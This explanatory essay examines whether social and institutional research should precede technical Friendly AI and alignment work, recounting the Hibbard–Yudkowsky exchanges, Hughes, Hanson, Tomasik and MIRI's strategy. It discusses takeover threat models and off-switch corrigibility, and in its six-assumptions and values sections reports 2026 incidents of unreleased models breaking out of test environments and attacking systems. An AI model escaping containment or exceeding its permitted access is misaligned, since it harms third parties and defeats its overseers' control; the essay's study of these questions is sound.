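# Should social science come before technical work on Friendly AI?

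## What does it mean to put social science before Friendly AI research?

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the term into use in 2001, and a small research programme on how to build such systems grew up around it. Since 2003 some writers have made the precedence claim, which holds that the study of society and its institutions should come before technical research on safe AI, or at least rank above it. They argue that the way people make, own and regulate a technology decides who gains from it. Their opponents reply that no law or agency can impose a safety method that nobody has found, so technical work must come first or run alongside social science.

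Researchers were still publishing versions of the claim in 2026. It is hard to judge because "before" can mean several things, and people who agree about the claim in one sense often disagree about it in another.

### From Friendly AI to alignment

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition covers behaviour and leaves open what mechanism produces it. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, described such an AI more simply as "nice rather than hostile".

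The Singularity Institute, a non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, published Yudkowsky's work. It later described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system improves itself. The self-improvement condition reflects a worry about a hard takeoff, in which one AI system goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its builders might then get no chance to correct a mistake.

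In late 2014 MIRI changed its vocabulary. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They split the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers fix the errors that a first version will contain. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *resolved who else prefers ai alignment to ai safety*, traces the phrase "AI alignment" to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The label spread through a newsletter and a new online forum in 2018, and by 2020 it was in the title of a popular book.

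*“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* separates "aimability", getting an AI to do what its owner or user intends, good or bad, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Friendly AI required both, but the technical work under discussion has since narrowed to technical alignment, the aimability half, which is research on making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. That research could succeed and still leave a good deal unresolved because, as *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) points out, a system can faithfully carry out its operator's intentions and still go against public values.

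Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals called alignment: doing the tasks that users set, avoiding harm to society in actual use, and avoiding a takeover by AI. They argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, a model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, but the same gain in competence could help a system with the wrong goals evade oversight. If alignment includes avoiding harm to society, then sociologists who study such harm already do alignment research, and it makes little sense to ask whether their work should come before it. The claim that social science should come first is clear only if alignment has the narrower, technical meaning.

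### Social science, governance and campaigning

Social and institutional science includes the parts of sociology, political science, economics, organisation studies and the history of technology that explain how groups, firms and states behave. An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles that shapes what people do, such as a court, a safety regulator, a treaty or a company board. Researchers typically ask questions such as why engineers report faults in some firms but not in others, or when rival states comply with an arms agreement.

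Psychology is a borderline case of the social science meant here. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, called for close collaboration between social scientists and machine-learning researchers on the human side of alignment. A social scientist who commented under the LessWrong post *link openai on why we need social scientists* agreed with the title but doubted that the paper's agenda was a social science agenda yet. The commenter objected that the paper treats human values as shared by the whole species, while sociology and anthropology broadly reject the idea of an essential core of human ethics. Most people who think social science should come first have institutions in mind, and experiments on how individuals answer questions would not satisfy them.

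Governance is the practice of steering how people build and use AI, through laws, agreements, company rules and norms. It relates to social science roughly as medical treatment relates to physiology. Legislators can pass AI laws with little evidence, and they can ignore what social scientists find. An argument that AI needs regulation soon therefore supports the precedence claim only if more research would improve that regulation in time.

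Political campaigning is also different, because its aim is to win a decision. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted a popular movement for AI that benefits everyone, and was encouraged by the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements. He made the proposal in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. Someone could join such a movement and still think that sociology would be of little use to it.

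### Technical risk and political risk

In the same exchange, Hibbard used "technical risk" to mean the risk that AI might escape all human control, and "political risk" to mean the risk that AI might enable a small group of humans to dominate the rest. Both terms can also cover lesser harms. In this broader sense, technical risk is the risk that an AI system does something its builders did not intend, and political risk is the risk that it harms other people by doing what its owners want. For example, a trading program that wipes out savings through a fault falls under technical risk, while a surveillance system that works exactly as a dictator ordered falls under political risk.

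The two risks are distinguished by their outcomes, but one kind of outcome can have the other kind of cause. Hibbard observed that once somebody knows how to build safe AI, getting everyone to build it that way becomes a political problem. Developers usually have to give up some capability, time or money to make a system safer. If a company skips a known precaution because of pressure from rivals and then loses control of its system, the harm is technical but the cause is competition. So research on institutions is relevant to both risks.

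Remedies for technical risk can also affect political risk. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) counts both control by AI and control by a few unelected people as bad futures, even if everyone is materially well off. It also raises concerns about safety measures that restrict advanced AI to a chosen few. Such measures might well lower technical risk but increase political risk.

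### Four readings of the precedence claim

"Social science should come before technical work" can be a claim about the calendar, about budgets, about logic or about who organises the field.

Putting social science first can mean that researchers should do the social work earlier and let the technical work wait for the results. A research director could accept this and still spend most of the money on mathematics. Six months of interviews about how AI companies make safety decisions would cost little and might show which technical tools those companies would adopt. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a weaker claim about timing. It grants that alignment research has value, but argues that waiting for a solution, which may never come, delays measures societies already need, and that resources should go into more resilient institutions now. This is a reason not to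 leave institutions until after alignment, but it doesn't show that they should come first. Soares and Fallenstein insist that theory must come first in safety-critical work, but they mean before people rely on the machine in practice, so social research could still come before the theory.

On the budget reading, the claim is that the next unit of money or talent does more good in social science than in technical research. Whether this is true depends on how much each field already has, as well as on how important each field is. Suppose hundreds of people work on the mathematics and almost nobody studies how states might verify a treaty on AI. A donor who thinks technical alignment is the harder and more important problem might still give the next grant to a political scientist, and see no reason for the mathematicians to stop and wait. Many arguments of this sort rely on the idea of differential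 intellectual progress, which means advancing knowledge that reduces risk faster than knowledge that increases it. Muehlhauser and a colleague, Anna Salamon, had used the idea to favour research on AI safety over research on AI capabilities. Others then asked whether social science should also count as risk-reducing knowledge.

On the logical reading, nobody can pose the technical questions properly without social science. "Make the system do what people intend" doesn't specify which people, or what should happen when their intentions conflict. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) gives this reading some support. Dönmez and Falenska note that social scientists distinguish values (broad goals such as equality) from norms (what people expect in a given setting, such as disclosing sources) and moral judgements (such as that lying is wrong). They also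 reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on the socially desirable behaviour of language systems. When annotators labelled what each paper was aligning its system towards, the most common label was "underspecified", and many papers did not define the population whose judgements should count.

That evidence concerns socially desirable behaviour and does not apply to every alignment problem. In MIRI's 2017 talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares described the problem of building a reliable off switch in terms of three conditions. An operator can switch the system into a suspended state; the system has no incentive to influence whether that happens; and if its ordinary work might damage the switch, it has an incentive to prevent the damage. Mathematicians can work on this problem without knowing whose values the system will serve.

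Social science can come first logically without coming first in the budget. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik writes that the social sciences "come logically prior to everything else", but he guesses that direct work on AI like MIRI's does more good per dollar than encouraging wider reflection in society.

On the remaining reading, social science organises the whole field, setting the questions and deciding where the results of other disciplines fit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) comes close to this view. Drawing on earlier disasters with complex technology, it argues that safety depends on the system of people, organisations, incentives and environments around an AI model, and it contrasts this approach with efforts to make the model itself more reliable. But its organising discipline is systems safety, an engineering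 tradition that has absorbed a good deal of social science, so sociologists would not obviously be in charge. One can also think social science indispensable without giving it this organising role. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls for collaboration between equals. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another in groups, calls for using sociology and institutional design alongside network science and psychology, with no discipline above the others.

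### Where the two sides disagree

Two yes-or-no questions capture most of the dispute: is alignment solved, and are institutions good? Alignment is "solved" if developers have a practical method that reliably makes an advanced system pursue the goals they intend. Institutions are "good" if they can hold all serious developers to safety rules and keep a small group from taking the benefits or the power for itself. The table gives each side's usual prediction.

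| | Good institutions | Bad institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment solved** | Social science first: a good outcome, since everyone uses the method and the public has a say in the goals. Technical work first: also a good outcome. | Social science first: disaster of the political kind, as AI serves its owners against everyone else, or developers leave the method unused. Technical work first: serious harm is possible, but a good outcome is at least within reach. |
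| **Alignment not solved** | Social science first: institutions hold back dangerous systems and pay for research until a method exists. Technical work first: delay at best, then disaster once anyone builds a powerful enough system. | Both sides: disaster. |

The sides agree where the two answers match and disagree about the mixed cells. Soares gave the technical side's ranking of those cells in the MIRI talk. He argued that worry about the wrong people getting advanced AI should wait until there is reason to think the right people could get good results from it, because without a technical solution, developers with good and bad intentions will produce equally bad outcomes. Someone who accepts this ranking can still worry about the top right cell. Muehlhauser told Hibbard that AI built to serve a narrow group was very worrying, and that he was unsure whether the technical or the political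 problem was harder.

Policy analysts have drawn similar grids. OECD (2024) sorted possible AI futures by whether global governance achieves safety and responsibility, and whether it achieves inclusion and access. That gave one ideal future, one worst case and two "suboptimal" ones. But both axes are policy priorities, so the grid leaves out safety problems that nobody knows how to solve.

The table oversimplifies because its axes affect each other. Good institutions would fund alignment research, making a solution more likely, and a cheap technical method would make rules easier to enforce. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also argues that agents trained for alignment can still produce harmful results together, which makes "solved" hard to define once many systems interact.

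The strongest argument for putting social science first is that people in institutions decide who builds advanced AI, whose goals it serves, whether anyone funds safety work and who can halt development. If those institutions work badly, a technical solution will either go unused or strengthen whoever owns it, so learning how to make them work should come first.

The strongest argument against putting social science first is that institutions can only enforce a safety method that exists, and that without one, even a wise and well-governed developer would cause the same disaster as a reckless one. Finding a method may take decades and nobody knows how much time there is, so technical researchers may be unable to make up the time they lose waiting for social science.

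## How did the dispute begin, and what did each side say from 2003 to 2013?

The dispute began on 9 May 2003, when Bill Hibbard posted a critique of the Singularity Institute to AGI and SL4, two mailing lists for people interested in advanced AI. He asked who would control such AI. The Institute hoped to build it, not just advise other developers on safety. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* quotes the Institute's statement from 2000 that it "seriously intends to build a true general intelligence", which Yudkowsky then thought would probably take eight to ten years.

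### Who would set the values?

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected to Yudkowsky's claims in *Creating Friendly AI* that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get Friendly AI right. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting individuals' good intentions is dangerous. He also thought the corporations and governments that built the largest AIs, rather than the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. He expected them to choose their own values, which were profits for corporations and political and military power for governments.

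Hibbard expected control of AI to pass from researchers to wealthy organisations. Individuals would have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But they would publish the ideas, sell them, or already be working for a wealthy organisation. A government might also seize the research and forbid publication, as Hibbard said the US government had done with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He expected the dangerous systems to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, which only wealthy organisations could operate. He concluded that only a strong public movement could get governments to regulate these organisations, through an agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules. His models were the regulations that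 restrain companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals or polluting the environment.

Several of Hibbard's technical objections were to gaps in the Institute's guidelines, which he expected wealthy owners to fill in whatever way suited them. The guidelines did not define words such as "valid" and "good", and they left an AI's programmers to choose the values that would guide its early learning.

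Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it values that represented the whole species. Fair procedures are easy to think of, he wrote, but it is hard to find any procedure that works. He described people who fought over which values to install as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because a company that tried to build an AI devoted to profit would show that it had not understood the problem, and would lose control of the result.

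Yudkowsky also denied that a good outcome would leave anyone with a prize to fight over. He argued that the people of 1900 were barbarians by present standards, and that people in the future will presumably think the same of us. A Friendly AI would need the human capacity for moral improvement, so nobody's current morality would prevail. He also thought that anyone able to build one would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They would therefore find a way to cooperate.

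Much of this depends on the idea that technical skill and decent purposes go together. Yudkowsky found it "hard to believe" that anyone who had mastered building a moral mind would use it for selfish ends, but he offered no evidence, and Hibbard's account of how organisations acquire their researchers' work gave a reason to doubt it. The idea looks weaker still if developers can make an AI follow instructions without first solving the deeper problem of morality, because they could then be both skilled and selfish. Yudkowsky did limit his claim, saying he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if powerful organisations owned programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, so the two men were partly discussing different kinds of AI.

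Yudkowsky could imagine regulations for AI development so simple and obvious that someone who didn't understand intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write any. He knew of no guidelines that would protect a researcher who didn't understand enough to have written them independently. He also saw no chance of making an unwilling developer produce a Friendly AI.

### The six assumptions

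Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's recommendations depended on, and rejected them all. Hibbard had not put them in these words, and his case did not need all of them. Later events have supported some of the assumptions much more than others.

1. *AIs are just very powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.* Most people do use AI in this way. But the Institute for Law & AI, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, describes incidents in 2026 in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one case 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that provides infrastructure for AI. Ordinary tools don't do this.

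2. *An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory and type of AI.* This is about half right. The leading developers train similar kinds of neural network in data centres that cost billions of dollars, much as Hibbard expected. But better algorithms have also made a large difference, so power is not simply proportional to computing.

3. *There is no "seed AI" that improves itself, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, because everyone's systems improve gradually and at roughly the same rate.* Events up to late 2026 fit this fairly well, since several companies have released a long series of models and none has left the rest far behind. However, AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so a hard takeoff could still happen.

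4. *Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can fully specify and understand.* Yudkowsky was right to reject this. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot write its goals down as they would write a line of code. The 2026 breakouts happened at companies with more money and expertise than almost anyone else.

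5. *Government workers can look at an AI design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.* They can't, and neither can the developers, because a trained network consists of billions of numbers and nobody can reliably read its goals from them. Legislators have found other things to ask for. The EU's AI Act makes providers of the most capable models track and report serious incidents, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points to legal uncertainty about how far this duty extends.

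6. *Officials can understand certain variables that make a difference to society, and the public's conflict of interest with developers over those variables matters more than the developers' greater competence.* Such variables do exist. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would set standards for cybersecurity and address catastrophic risks, and it has drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). These rules concern how companies behave, though, and not what an AI wants. It is not yet clear whether they would do more good than the developers' freedom to use their own judgement.

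Yudkowsky thought there would be "nothing worth voting on" unless the sixth assumption held. But voters can have good reason to care how a company secures its models, or whether it reports accidents, even when no official can inspect a model's values. Regulators still cannot simply order companies to install good values, because the fourth and fifth assumptions fail.

### Hibbard's draft regulation

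On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said none of them had managed it so far. Three days later Hibbard (2003), also in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, sent a draft. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. He was confident only that AI would probably be unsafe without regulation.

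Hibbard's rule covered any device that learned and could perform at least a certain number of mathematical operations per second, which he guessed should be about 10<sup>15</sup>. Human happiness had to be the device's only initial "reinforcement value", meaning the thing its learning rewards. Experts in human behaviour would train a second algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and this algorithm would supply that value. The rule would not cover most weather models, because they don't learn, and people could apply for exemptions for other harmless programs.

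He described two ways to enforce it. Under the strict version, only a government project the size of the Manhattan Project would be allowed to build learning machines above the limit, perhaps with several competing designs, and the national academies of engineering and science would oversee the reviews. Since there are few chip factories, the government could require every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N to detect when it was running in a large cluster and to stop working unless the site had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Under the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and persuaded them that the designs complied.

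Hibbard named some ways the plan could fail, such as human-level intelligence needing only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second or a dictator buying a million PlayStations. An agency would also have had to keep revising the limit as hardware improved. A single high-end AI chip now performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

The draft met part of Yudkowsky's challenge, because inspectors can count chips, license buildings and sit in on design meetings without understanding how a mind works. But they also had to check that each machine valued human happiness, and nobody knew how to make a machine do that reliably. If the happiness detector was a bad idea, strict enforcement would have made every large AI project adopt it.

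Hibbard also argued that people resent changes that others force on them, so anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe outcome should let the public take part in deciding. He later wrote that the Institute's side had shown contempt for the democratic process, which reminded him of arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Could a small group win the race?

By 2005 the Institute had a new theory, Collective Volition, in which a powerful AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want and act on that prediction. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought the theory was an improvement but still left out politics in the years before such an AI existed. As he read the theory, people should not fight over the design of AI, because well-meaning and malicious designers were equally likely to produce an unfriendly one. He took this to imply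 that the Institute had to build AI before anyone else.

Hibbard doubted that the Institute could win the race against Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they carried on or publicised their work. His precedent was George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who ran into similar trouble after filing a patent application for an encryption device in 1977. The precedent is weaker than Hibbard made it sound because, as he noted himself, the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress cryptography research. His doubts about the race have held up better, since the Institute never built an advanced AI and Google became one of the leading developers.

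He also asked what would happen if the AI found that humanity had no single collective wish. Under the theory, the AI would then decline to create superintelligent minds, but that would not stop other people from creating them. If the Institute's supporters then turned to politics and tried to ban AI, Hibbard thought they would lose, because voters would be getting enormous benefits from it. The gap he had found was real, because a safety method that only one group uses does not protect people from everyone else's machines. Yudkowsky's answer depended on a hard takeoff, in which the first system to succeed would leave nobody else time to build another.

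James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, took the argument to the Institute's own conference in September 2007. In his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes 2007), he agreed that advanced AI was likely and probably very dangerous, because it could magnify the malice and stupidity of the people who controlled it and because it might form aims of its own. He called Friendly AI a good project, but he expected its main lesson to be about making people friendly, especially powerful people. He said that sociologists already study something smarter than a person, because organisations have memories, intentions and ways of reproducing themselves. He also doubted that a friendly AI would stay friendly, since it could edit its own motives.

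Hughes thought the movement had a religious habit of mind, in which people admit that the apocalypse is possible but assume that a few programmers will save everyone. People who worry about nuclear war work on arms control and diplomacy, and he wanted the same kind of work on AI. His example was the Storm Worm, malicious software in the news that week, which had reportedly taken over up to two million computers and was automatically attacking the researchers who tried to study it. He had looked for cybersecurity experts who were thinking about future threats from AI and found very few. He pointed to an existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement between 40 countries to restrict trade in items such as cryptographic software and supercomputers. He also suggested licensing dangerous capabilities and reserving the most powerful systems for governments.

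Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the same event, had offered the Human Genome Project as a model. According to Hughes, the project set aside 5% of its funding to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetic research. This is at most a modest version of the claim that social science should come first, since the social research runs alongside the technical work and gets a small share of the money.

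Hughes noticed that an international force policing the internet for rogue AI would probably need its own AI, which would have to be loyal to the human institutions in charge. He had no method for making it loyal, so his main institutional proposal depended on solving a version of the problem that the Friendly AI researchers were working on.

### Law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson, an economist, made a different case for institutions. After the 2009 Singularity Summit he attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) replied that someone who had to emigrate would look for a country with good products at low prices, demand for their skills and protection from theft and violence, rather than start by surveying the inhabitants' values. He argued that people should likewise want robots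 that are capable, productive and law-abiding, and that what a robot wants matters little if it gets it through voluntary trade.

This works best while people still have something to sell. For the period when robots far surpass humans, Hanson changed the comparison to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees do little work, so they need the locals to respect their property. He thought robots would respect human property if the same law protected people and kept the peace among robots.

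Readers objected that robots might exterminate people or turn everything into paperclips. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson quoted his 1994 essay, which said that short people could in theory meet tonight and kill all the tall people, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. A later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, applied similar thinking to the goal of proving that an AI and all its successors would keep good values. Hanson thought it far easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve specific loyalties.

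The comparison with short people depends on the stronger group being internally divided and closely mixed with the weaker one, and a single dominant AI would be neither. Another commenter objected that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Relying on law would then not avoid the technical problem, because somebody would still have to make the robots law-abiding.

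*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response to Hanson, explains why outsiders might still prefer rules. Nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent being will do, so its conduct is poor evidence of its values. The same problem already arises with companies. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its employees proper toilet breaks, but could hardly establish whether its break policy is the best by everybody's values. Also, only the programmer chooses an AI's values, and everyone else has to trust the programmer. The post concludes that values matter most if one AI quickly becomes powerful enough to control everything, and that rules matter more if AI improves in steps and society keeps a say. This is the clearest statement in the early debate of what the choice between law and values depends on. It also explains why Yudkowsky, who expected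 a hard takeoff, had so little interest in legislation.

### Would a capable machine learn what people value?

Hibbard could put politics first because he thought the technical problem was fairly manageable. In 2001 he had proposed machines that would learn to recognise human happiness and take it as their basic reward. Yudkowsky criticised this in a draft book chapter, asking whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligent machine could tell a picture from a person.

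Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that this misunderstood the danger. He argued that the code is the machine itself, not something programmers hand to the machine and ask it to give back if something looks wrong. While the system is young, it cannot make billions of tiny faces, so trainers never get the chance to mark them as a mistake. By the time it can, the trainers' frowns count for very little against the vast number of smiles it has made. The machine would understand that people meant something else, but it would have no reason to care. Yudkowsky added that Hibbard seemed to regard Friendly AI as a relatively easy theoretical problem and the main issue as political.

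Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed the same question between April and July 2012, and agreed on more than the earlier quarrel would suggest. Both thought that AI with general human abilities was likely in the 21st century, that it could be disastrous or wonderful, that good results would take careful effort, and that people were unlikely to stop technological progress voluntarily. Both also wanted faster research on safety. Hibbard had one shared statement changed to mention "other serious risks" as well as existential ones, because extinction was not his main fear.

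Hibbard argued that people learn what others value by living close to them, so a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", so a machine might learn what people want and still pursue something else. He said that getting the first superintelligence to care about human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He also thought the instruction "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" was too confused to program. Nobody could say precisely who counts as human, whether "values" means what people want now or what they would want after reflection, or how to combine different people's wishes.

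Hibbard accepted that there was no perfect way to combine human preferences. But he argued that every reasonable person regards human extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so he expected any adequate method to rule it out. Muehlhauser answered that some philosophers do think extinction would be better than continued suffering, and that many people consider some fates worse than death. He added that a very powerful machine that interpreted its goals literally could avoid extinction and still produce a future everyone would hate, such as one in which it had lobotomised them. Hibbard said these philosophers did not represent human values, and that a machine with an accurate model of human values would relieve suffering in other ways. They never resolved this. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem and attributed their different assessments to intuition.

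The behaviour of later AI systems supports part of each view. Language models have learned much about what people value from human writing, roughly as Hibbard predicted. But the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 presumably knew enough about those values to tell that their developers would disapprove, and they broke out anyway. This favours Muehlhauser's distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it.

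Hibbard's best point about institutions was about the economy. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had written that achieving economic stability ultimately depends on being smart enough to work out how. Hibbard answered that people largely know how already, by limiting debt for individuals and banks and enforcing honest accounting, but that politics makes the limits hard to impose. If he was right, people could also find a technical solution for AI and be unable to make companies use it.

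He also thought it was impossible to slow down AI research, because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and doctors all had strong reasons to speed it up. Muehlhauser thought it was very difficult but not impossible. He thought campaigners might win over a few key researchers, just as conscience had led Joseph Rotblat to leave the Manhattan Project. Or governments might come to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, although that could set off an arms race.

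Muehlhauser was unsure whether the technical or the political problem was harder, but he did not conclude that his institute should divide its effort evenly. He said his biggest problem was a shortage of good technical researchers. He also doubted that a better-informed public would make wise decisions about AI, though he suspected that experts think just as badly. Neither man cited political scientists' research on how informed voters choose.

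### Tomasik's case for waiting

Brian Tomasik gave the plainest statement that social science comes logically first in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote it in October 2013 and last revised it in December 2015. He mainly wanted to reduce suffering, including any that AI systems might cause or experience. He feared that technology would give people extremely powerful tools before society had worked out how to use them. As a rough rule, he thought faster technology was probably harmful on balance and more social science probably beneficial. He valued effort in the humanities and the pure natural sciences less than the same effort in social science, because he thought social science was logically prior to them.

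The essay gives little direct argument for that priority and relies mostly on a thought experiment. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but by less than they did over the following centuries. They would have had worse political structures and social norms and less understanding of philosophy, so they would have made worse decisions about what the AI should do. By the same reasoning, people today should want society to become wiser before anyone builds general AI.

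Most readers would probably not want a medieval king to choose the goals of a superintelligence. This example supports delay more clearly than it supports social science. Europeans did not give up serfdom and religious war mainly because scholars had studied institutions, and extra centuries would also have given mathematicians time to work on technical safety. The example shows that institutions matter a great deal to the outcome, but not whether research on institutions improves them.

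Tomasik raised several objections himself. Present conditions are fairly good and might get worse, for example through another cold war. Growth may encourage trade, tolerance and democracy, so slowing it could do harm. Delay might also backfire if only careful people slowed down, because careless people would then reach AI first. He therefore wanted reflection to spread across all countries at once. He also stressed that his categories were broad averages with many exceptions, since some technologies spread wisdom, such as the internet, which made Wikipedia possible.

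His practical suggestions were mostly indirect. They included education in the liberal arts, wider exposure to other people's points of view, and better forecasting in government, although he worried that armies might use it in an arms race. His suggestion closest to AI was to design international political structures that would let countries cooperate on it and avoid a race.

Tomasik thought direct work like MIRI's was more valuable per dollar than a very broad kind of education, but he doubted that the difference was vast, because people who think more carefully are also better at identifying which problems matter most. A narrower project on AI treaties might have done better in that comparison. He listed such work as a possible priority but did not estimate its value.

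### Why MIRI chose technical research

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics to discuss MIRI's strategy. The critics were Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is an edited transcript of the meeting.

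Yudkowsky argued that MIRI should do the work itself because "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", and he didn't expect that to change. He had little hope of making a project's AI safe by handing over results 30 years later. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, far more than anyone in the field then did, and design the whole system around it. He was, in effect, pessimistic about institutions. Hibbard had seen similar failings and wanted people to reform the institutions, while Yudkowsky wanted a small group to work around them.

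Muehlhauser had moved MIRI's focus from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, for more varied reasons. Nobody else was doing the technical work, while other organisations had taken over strategy research and community building. Technical problems attracted more brilliant people, who might then also think about strategy, and universities took more interest in technical results. These reasons concerned what MIRI was well placed to do and what others had neglected, so they would lose much of their force once many others entered the field.

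One of Muehlhauser's reasons does challenge the logical priority of social science. He expected researchers to gain some strategic insights only by trying to build Friendly AI. For example, an AI with almost the right values might produce a future worse than one in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. A strategist would want to know how common such near misses are and how much more work it takes to get past them, and Muehlhauser did not expect to find out "from a philosopher's chair". If he is right, social scientists who advise governments on AI may need technical results before they know what to recommend.

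The critics did not argue for social science either. The list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published afterwards is mostly about how AI would work and how to involve universities. Karnofsky thought researchers could best solve many of the hardest problems later, with the help of more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky feared that there might be no time by then. Amodei suggested that an AI with badly flawed foundations would probably fail before it became dangerous, so safety and competence might go together. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe, but that working isn't enough. Failed predictions correct a system's false beliefs, he argued, but nothing similar corrects its goals.

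Two of the disagreements concerned people. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety in a useful way, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Steinhardt thought more technical work on safety would reduce the political work needed, because developers could then add safety at a later stage. With less technical work, they would have to build it in from the beginning, and somebody would have to persuade them to do so.

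Not everyone connected with MIRI put technical work first at every stage. Kaj Sotala, who worked there, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed responses to advanced AI in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They listed regulation and methods for confining AI systems among the most promising responses for the medium term, but favoured technical approaches, such as AI that learns human values, for the long term.

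Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, judged that MIRI's plan of about 2013 was bad even given what people knew then. Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, gave five reasons. It relied on the group's own untested philosophy of ethics. A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world. Most of the public would not have trusted them with that power. The plan also encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. At least two of these reasons are political, and the one about concentrated power is close to Hibbard's. But Dai wanted to pause or slow AI and enhance human intelligence, rather than put sociologists in charge. MIRI itself later turned towards policy, according to readers' comments on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy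 Update*.

Some replies disputed the history. One commenter, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, remembered a plan to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. Others pointed to a video posted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one.

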